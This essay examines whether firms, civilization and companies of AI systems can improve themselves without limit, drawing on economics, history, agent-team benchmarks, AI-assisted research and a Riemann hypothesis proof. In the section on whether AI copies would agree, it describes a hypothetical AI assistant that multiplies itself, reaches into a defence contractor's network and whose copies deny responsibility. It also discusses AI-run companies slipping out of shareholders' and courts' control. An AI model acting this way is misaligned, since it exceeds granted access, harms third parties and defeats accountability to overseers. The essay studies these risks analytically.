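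The sceptic later framed the disagreement better. Organizations improve themselves all the time, and the question is whether their improvement stops far short of where an AI's would. The developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, use Eclipse to write Eclipse, so each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to *k* others that nobody could have made without it. If *k* is a half, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total that never exceeds two, including the first. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches ten. The improvements go on without limit only if *k* is at least one. Yudkowsky calls the returns on reinvesting intelligence the key issue, and for organizations they have evidently been too low to sustain unlimited improvement.

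### The part a firm can't change

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital that a corporation's intelligence consists almost entirely of human brains, which the corporation can't redesign. It can change who reports to whom, who sees which figures and how people reach decisions. He thinks more ambitious redesigns tend to slow the company down with bureaucracy. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West offer some support. In data on more than 23,000 listed companies, they found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, though this may partly be because low-margin businesses, such as supermarkets, need a lot of staff.

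We can use Amdahl's formula to see how much the fixed part matters. Suppose engineers' individual thinking takes two-fifths of the time needed to design an aircraft, and meetings, approvals and waiting take the rest. A reorganization that eliminated the rest would make the firm two and a half times as fast, and further reorganization couldn't speed it up. The firm could also hire cleverer engineers, but only within the range of human ability, and it would have to compete with rivals for them. A civilization can't improve this way because it has nobody outside itself to hire.

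The reading group suggested some ways an organization might still take off. It might discover a drug that sharpens its employees' minds, or a much faster way for them to share information and throw out bad ideas. To pull ahead of its rivals, it would also have to keep the discovery secret or rely on a method so taboo that no one else would use it. Only the drug would get around Yudkowsky's limit, because it would change the employees' brains.

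Firms have also got around this limit by moving some of the thinking into machines. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes technology companies that routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, which no committee could do, for instance to move drivers to where they expect customers. But if a firm improves because its software does, its progress depends on how much software can improve, and is little evidence of what people can achieve by organizing.

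### Why the best firms don't take over

Evolution produced the human brain without understanding it, so perhaps competition could improve firms even if no manager knows how. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition alone is far too weak to do this. He relies on a result from evolutionary biology called Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

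change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Relative fitness is the number of successors something leaves divided by the average, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose half of all firms inspect their machines daily and leave an average of 1.1 successors each, while the others leave 0.9. The covariance between daily inspection and relative fitness is 0.05, so the share of firms with daily inspections rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation. If successors always kept their parents' habits, the share would reach 88 per cent after ten generations.

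But suppose a new firm copies its parent only half the time, and otherwise has an even chance of adopting the inspections. The share of firms with inspections then rises slowly to just under 55 per cent and stays there, because imperfect copying cancels the gains from competition in each generation.

Yudkowsky thinks firms copy themselves badly because much of a firm's character comes from its top people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA picks up about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage can take 768 generations to spread through a population and remain intact for the next useful gene to build on. Even if firms copied themselves perfectly, Yudkowsky estimates they have had ten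 generations at most.

Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but Yudkowsky thinks it accounts for only a few of the bits in a firm's design. By his measure of optimization power, eliminating half of the firms contributes one bit. A complex feature may take hundreds of bits to specify, and he thinks those come from the people who thought of it. He compares bankruptcy to the way we are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time, which doesn't make future stars burn longer.

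Branwen agrees that firms vary and that competition selects among them, but says they can't replicate. If they could, he argues, every industry might by now consist of the hyper-efficient descendants of a single firm from fifty years ago. In fact, a spin-off may have none of whatever made its parent successful. He adds that bankruptcy teaches managers very little. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions, and at the end its owners learn only whether it survived, not whether they hired the wrong accountant, put the headquarters in the wrong city or were just unlucky.

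A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that firms can copy each other's good ideas without reproducing. This is a serious objection, because imitation could spread an improvement in months. Another reader answered that W. Edwards Deming and others had been urging American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control since the 1930s, but few had done so half a century later.

### Improvements that firms pass up

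The best evidence on how well firms imitate one another comes from a randomized trial with large textile firms in India. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) compared randomly chosen plants that received free management consulting with plants that didn't. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, as they improved quality and efficiency and held less stock. Within three years, the firms that received the consulting had opened more plants.

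The consultants recommended practices that were already publicly known. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, firms that didn't record defects, stock or the time machines stood idle had apparently heard of doing so but didn't believe it would raise profits. They often didn't know that other practices, such as daily factory meetings, existed. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, but it fits the earlier point that a firm can adopt only ideas its directors recognize as good. Bad management may also make a firm less able to notice that it is badly managed.

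Competition hadn't forced the badly managed firms out of business either. Bloom and colleagues think this was because managers at better firms had limited time, so those firms couldn't easily expand and replace the badly managed ones.

For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants were still managed much better than the others, but they had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that directors were short of time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. In an intelligence explosion, improvements would lead to more improvements, but the treated plants didn't even keep all the practices they had.

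The trial included only 17 firms, all in one industry, and larger or more sophisticated companies may learn faster. Selection among firms also has some effect. Bloom and Sadun found that management is better on average where competition is stronger, and that older firms are better managed than young ones. They attribute about 30 per cent of the differences in productivity between firms, and between countries, to differences in management.

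Large companies also neglect promising ways to think better. Yudkowsky's example is the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. He says that extremely few companies have set one up, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers, and Branwen says that companies only "dabble" in them. Neither gives any figures. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that such markets at Google, Ford and a third company were more accurate than the companies' own experts. Managers may not want that accuracy, since a manager has a good reason to close a market that gives their project a one in five chance of finishing on time.

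### Old firms

If firms could build each improvement on the last, we would expect old firms to be much less likely to die than young ones. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues tested this with data on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. Companies of every age died at about the same rate, and about half were gone within ten years.

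Few of these deaths were failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent and bankruptcies for only 4.5 per cent, and a company may attract a buyer because it is good at what it does. A constant death rate also doesn't fit very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if a hundred million companies all died at this rate, about 4,500 would last a century but none would last two centuries. Some European and Japanese companies are much older. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

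Using American and British data, however, Richmond and Roehner (2022) find in *On the Mortality of Companies* that a company's risk of dying falls for the first 20 to 30 years and then rises roughly exponentially, much as it does in people.

On either account, a company can't expect to get steadily safer as it ages. Companies may still be improving, though. If every company in an industry improves at the same pace, each can be as likely to disappear as companies were fifty years earlier. The figures are strongest as evidence against the idea that one firm might pull ahead and stay there.

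### Civilization and the price of ideas

Civilization copies its improvements better than firms do, because a printed proof is the same in every copy, while a spin-off may lose the knowledge that made its parent successful. Writing let people keep ideas that nobody remembered, printing made those ideas easier to spread, science gave strangers a way to check one another's claims, and the firm let thousands of people work to a single plan. Through these changes, civilization has redesigned at least the part of its thinking that goes on between brains. It has also trained individual brains better. Branwen notes that only the most skilled mathematicians once knew calculus, which schools now teach to teenagers, and that chess grandmasters have become steadily younger as training has improved.

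We can measure what progress costs by using an equation from the economics of growth:

growth of ideas = research effort × research productivity.

Economists can't count ideas directly, so they measure growth by the percentage improvement in something that ideas make better, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as much research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) as it did then. Each researcher therefore contributes less than an eighteenth as much percentage growth as before.

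An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), estimates that research effort across all the main chip companies rose by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on how each company's research is weighted. For Intel alone the factor is 347, largely because Intel did very little research in 1971. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. The paper reports similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine, and in more than 85 per cent of the firms it examines. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

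The size of the decline depends on what we count as one idea. Equitable Growth calls it strange to treat exponential growth as normal. Chips became about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. Measured by the density each researcher adds, today's researchers are more than a million times as productive as those of the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues concede in the earlier version that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

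Their percentages are still the right measure for a question about runaway improvement. In the earlier version they use the formula

growth rate of *A* = *αS*/*A*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They estimate that *β* is about 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for chips. For the economy, this means that each doubling of *A* makes further percentage growth 2^3.4, or about 10.6, times as hard. Progress can therefore speed up only if each doubling also brings in more than 10.6 times as much research. For chips, 15 per cent more would be enough. No society gets ten times as many researchers by becoming twice as productive, since people take more than twenty years to become researchers and most of them do something else.

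### When ideas fed more people

Over much longer periods, progress did speed up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, which everyone else can then use for free, so technology should improve faster when there are more people. Before industry, better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones, because people had more children when there was more food. If both are true, the population's percentage growth rate should be proportional to its size.

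The historical estimates fit this surprisingly well. About four million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and over the next five thousand years the population grew by about 0.0045 per cent a year. In 1960 there were about three billion people, and the population was growing by nearly 2 per cent a year. It was about 750 times as large, and its growth rate was about 400 times as high.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, when European ships were beginning to reconnect them, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out.

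The ancient population figures are partly guesswork, and five places are a small sample. Larger landmasses also had more plant and animal species that people could domesticate, which may explain much of the difference. But if Kremer is broadly right, civilization has already gone through a slow version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which new ideas allowed populations to grow and larger populations produced more ideas.

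When something's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and it would reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population and calculated that the date would be 13 November 2026. The world had a little over eight billion people in 2026. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen, because people had fewer children as they became richer.

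Kremer's evidence that more people produce more total progress is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' evidence that each researcher adds less percentage growth than researchers did a generation earlier. Population growth could make up for this decline as long as new ideas led to more people. Since that stopped, countries have kept up growth mostly by moving a larger share of their people into research, which they can't do indefinitely.

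By the same formula, if the American estimate held at any scale, a planet like Bostrom's MegaEarth, with a constant number of researchers a million times that of an otherwise identical Earth, would never be more than about 58 times as productive (a million raised to the power 1/3.4). This extrapolates far beyond the data, and with a smaller *β* the advantage would be much larger. Kremer also considered the possibility that researchers make one another more productive, so that doubling their number would more than double the flow of ideas.

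### Minds that someone can edit

All this evidence is about adding more minds of the same kind. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by what it costs to hire researchers, which allows for later recruits being less talented. But every recruit's brain has much the same design as people's brains had in 10,000 BC. Redesigning researchers' minds would be like raising *α*, which the formula treats as a constant. The historical data can't show how much *α* could rise or how quickly the gains would run out.

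A corporation can change how its members work together, but Yudkowsky expects an AI to gain much more from redesigning itself because it could also improve its own algorithms. Some critics reply that improvements to algorithms will run out too, since nothing beats the best possible method for a problem, and some problems probably stay hard even with that method. With the best known methods for finding the shortest route through a list of cities, for example, doubling the computing power lets a computer handle only about one more city.

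That limit applies only to finding the perfect route, though, and a delivery company can do very well with a good one. The limit also doesn't show how close human brains already are to the best possible methods for designing aircraft or doing physics. Nobody could begin to measure the returns from redesigning a researcher's mind until AI systems started helping to build their successors.

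## What changes when the members are AI systems

Many of a firm's limits come from being staffed by people. Boeing can't copy its best engineer, give one manager another's memories, or rewrite the way anyone thinks. A firm of AI systems could in principle do all of this. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system's memories along with its code, pause the copies and restart them when there is work, and let each learn from what the others have seen. They also estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

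Boeing can't meet their definition of superintelligence, but a company of AI systems might. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a human, together formed a superintelligence, even if none of them was smarter than a person.

### A company of copies

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company staffed by AI systems, though he is only 25 per cent sure that this is roughly right. His example is Google, where the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees most of the work of about 200,000 employees through filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai, which could review every code change and answer every customer. A central copy would keep sending out specialized versions of itself and absorbing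 what they learned. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for the central copy, since one good strategic decision can be worth billions.

Replacing human members with AI systems would remove much of the time and effort that coordination takes. Genewein and colleagues think an AI chief executive could almost literally "talk" to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary. Some steps would still have to happen in order, but the wait between them would be shorter.

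More communication may not always be better, though. Patel suggests in a note that AI staff might do well to keep exchanging something like words instead of raw internal states, because compressing a thought forces the speaker to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who thinks people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little of what they think.

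Copying an AI system increases the quantity of a company's work more than it improves the quality of its ideas, unless the original is exceptional. In Miles's model, the best idea from a thousand people who share half of the variance in their ideas scores about 146. Copies of one system have the same training, so they would presumably think much more alike. If they share nine-tenths of the variance, which is a guess, the best idea from a thousand copies scores only about 120, the same as the best from four people thinking independently. But if the company copies a system whose ideas average 140 instead of 100, the best idea from a thousand copies scores about 160. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much cleverer a group of near-identical language models can be than a single one.

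Copying would also let companies evolve. Human firms copy themselves badly, but an automated company could open a branch with exactly the same staff, habits and memories as the original. Patel, who quotes Branwen on this point, expects automated firms to differ from human ones as much as complex organisms differ from bacteria.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because dealing with outsiders is costly, and Patel infers that firms will grow much larger as their internal dealings get cheaper. But he doesn't think the usefulness of copying makes it inevitable that one company will take over the whole economy. A company's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses reveal the drift, so on this view even a superhuman firm would need a market around it.

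### Whether the copies would agree

Patel says that an automated Google would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, because every copy would share the central copy's goals. If so, the company would easily pass the test of unity that human firms and markets fail.

Copies of one system needn't share a goal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI system's aims depend on its instructions and accumulated memories as well as its training. Two copies with different tasks may therefore work against each other, and systems from rival developers may cooperate closely. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's.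 Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and every one still running denies responsibility. To punish the culprit, a court would first have to decide how many agents there were.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation that AI systems run and identifiable people own. An AI system would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money in its name. AI managers that gave this authority to systems with other goals would lose money and computing power, and companies that kept making the mistake would fail. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the surviving companies to have coherent goals. Yudkowsky thought this kind of selection was far too weak to shape human firms. It would be stronger among companies that could copy themselves accurately, but it would favour coherence whether or not the goal was good for people. Arbel and colleagues rely on the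 threat of having to pay damages to keep these companies lawful, which works only while the courts are stronger than the companies.

Genewein and colleagues expect some automated corporations to become group agents, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. This seems more plausible for a company of varied AI systems than for a company of copies of one system. The board in List and Pettit's example could reach a decision that every director opposed, but only because the directors disagreed about the premises. A company of copies that agreed about everything would be better described as one agent doing many things at once.

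The principal-agent problem would also move rather than disappear. Patel expects it to get worse between the AI systems running the company, which would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. Today's shareholders get some protection from employees who resign, complain or talk to journalists, but a company of like-minded copies would have no such employees.

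### One mind or a society

Patel's company would look like a single mind from outside. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the future to look more like a city. They think the traditional picture of one enormous mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong", and that policies against it may be aimed at a technology that will never exist.

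Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better brains. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations without having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

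They also point to debates within a single AI model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, do this partly by simulating debates between different points of view, with questions and corrections. After amplifying them, the researchers concluded that the debates cause the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the debates became more common when researchers rewarded models only for accurate reasoning.

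This finding fits one mind as well as it fits a society. The voices in a model's reasoning come from the same network, and each has access to everything the others have written. That is more like a person thinking something over than like a city. Calling the result one mind or many may be mostly a choice of words.

Whether the members have different goals matters much more. Evans and colleagues want AI systems with different values to check one another, so that a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's system might assess one that the executive uses. These checks need independent systems, which a million copies of one model with the same goal would not be.

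Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied to the essay on his blog in March 2026 with *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He calls Evans and colleagues his role models but finds their argument hollow. He argues that groups are stupid as well as intelligent, and takes the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. He suggests that the intelligence of groups may once have outweighed their stupidity and that the two may now balance, in which case AI agents that learned from our knowledge would reach the same limit. He doesn't claim to know this, but wants people to find out before they go further and to stop arguing from analogies with human society. He also distrusts promises from people with a stake in them, and Evans and both co-authors belong to a research team at Google.

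The wall now looks unlikely, at least in mathematics, where AI systems went well beyond existing knowledge later in the year. Falling returns were never strong evidence for it, because research can advance even as each researcher produces less. Holme's distrust of the analogy has held up better, and researchers can test teams of AI agents to find out what they gain.

### Teams against single agents

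Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. Each team was allowed the same total computation as the single agent, so the comparison tests the effect of organizing the work differently rather than using more computation.

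| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's score. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The single agent had to do these tasks in turn and didn't look widely enough.

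In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In one team, the first agent researched the recipe, the second checked a stock of materials that all the agents could see, and only the third did anything necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages.

Averaged over all the tasks, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied so much that this average means little. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could manage more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Mistakes spread much further when agents worked separately than when a coordinator checked their work.

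The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may coordinate better. But newer models also do better alone, which by the 45 per cent pattern leaves less for a team to add. Mieczkowski and colleagues' later tests, discussed earlier with Amdahl's law, found the same weakness on serial work. So even a collective of copied agents gains more on work that can be divided, such as building an airliner, than on serial work, such as a game of Go.

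A company that can afford more computing power needn't keep to a fixed budget, though. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 hours of searching, or ten years' work for one person if the agents worked at human speed. The job suits a large group because each agent can search a different part of the data.

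Whether the agents discovered anything new is disputed. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the same dispute. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

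If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did the work but people gave them the idea of where to look. Even if Anthropic is right, a small human team had already found much the same thing, so the episode is better evidence that the agents were fast than that they thought well. It also suggests a drawback of the shared memory that Patel hopes for, because a company that pooled everything its copies learned would find it very hard to show where an idea had come from.

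### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve itself. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, a process the paper compares to genetic change. They can leave behind proofs, software and other work for later systems to learn from, as people do through culture. They can also divide their labour and use the resources this saves to grow and specialize further. Civilization has relied heavily on culture and specialization, but human genes change very slowly, whereas an AI developer can change a system's code at any time. Improvements should also last longer than they did in the Indian textile plants, because software runs the same way until somebody changes it.

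In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful, but rating errors alone seem unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

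Even if the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time at all, the other 74 per cent would limit the speed-up to a factor of about 1.35. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated a larger acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It judged from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. If both estimates are right, Claude must also have sped up work that people led, or done far more of some kinds of work than people would have had time for. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

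No human firm has managed this, since Boeing can't use its engineers to design better engineers. Whether an intelligence explosion will follow depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more. Research could double in pace early on either way. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why the process might slow down. Researchers who think very fast still have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments, and factories still have to make the chips. AI systems may also learn to produce research faster than anyone learns to judge it.

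### The Riemann hypothesis

Judging is much less of an obstacle in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function (the points where its value is zero) lie on one vertical line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and many theorems assume that he was right. Until the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved only that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros are on the line.

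In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this figure to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with two more recent lines of work. Mathematicians had all of these pieces but hadn't put them together.

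Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the company's mathematicians, released a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they found it.

The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the sense in which *x*² is zero twice over at *x* = 0, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.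 For a sum of a million terms, the chain would have a thousand lifts, the square root of a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish mathematicians. His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read it all, and hardly anyone will. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it. A separate short file let readers confirm that it proved the right statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports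 that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the checking programs. Lean can accept a step whose purpose nobody sees, whereas a good Go player may reject a winning move because its purpose isn't clear yet.

The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so its proof tests how clever mathematicians had been as a community. Together they had proved far more than any one of them could have, and by that loose standard they were superintelligent at mathematics and still are. But the proof counts against any stronger claim, because it needed no experiment or new data, and both Stepanov's argument and theta lifts had been in the literature for decades. The August result is an even clearer case, since it mostly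 combined published work. Mathematicians in 2025 were therefore not efficient relative to Claude, whether or not they were efficient relative to an outside observer.

One could object that mathematicians never attacked the Riemann hypothesis together. Nobody organized anything like Genewein and colleagues' huge teams of experts, and many mathematicians sensibly avoided a problem that could take up a whole career and yield nothing. The 167 years without a proof therefore don't show the most the community could have done. This is only a partial defence, because deciding what to work on and noticing which papers belong together are a large part of thinking.

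Forecasters didn't expect the proof so soon either. In July the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was for a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still 2035. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Alpöge's timeline was complete by 16 November, but what he knew doesn't seem to have affected the forecast. Thiokol's share price may have been a better guide because people who knew something could profit from it immediately.

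Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. How far this extends to AI research depends on how much of it is testable. It is easy to test whether a new model scores higher on a set of problems, but much harder to test whether it will behave well in situations nobody has thought of.

One could also say that the mathematical community proved the hypothesis, with Claude as its latest instrument. Claude learned mathematics largely from what mathematicians had written, and the proof depends on Mathlib, a library that many people had built up piece by piece. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians spent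 five eight-hour days finishing a proof of the prime number theorem in Lean. Anyone can now reuse the results they added to the library.

There would probably have been no verified proof in November 2026 without these contributions, or without those of Stepanov, Alpöge or Claude. We therefore can't divide the credit by asking whose work was necessary, just as we couldn't for Read's pencil. It makes more sense to ask what each supplied. The community supplied the question, most of the techniques and the means of checking the answer, but it hadn't found the way to combine the techniques. We don't usually credit Einstein's teachers with general relativity because he learned physics from them. Alpöge credits Claude with much of the last stretch and himself with the route to it, and he expects the proof to become much simpler soon.
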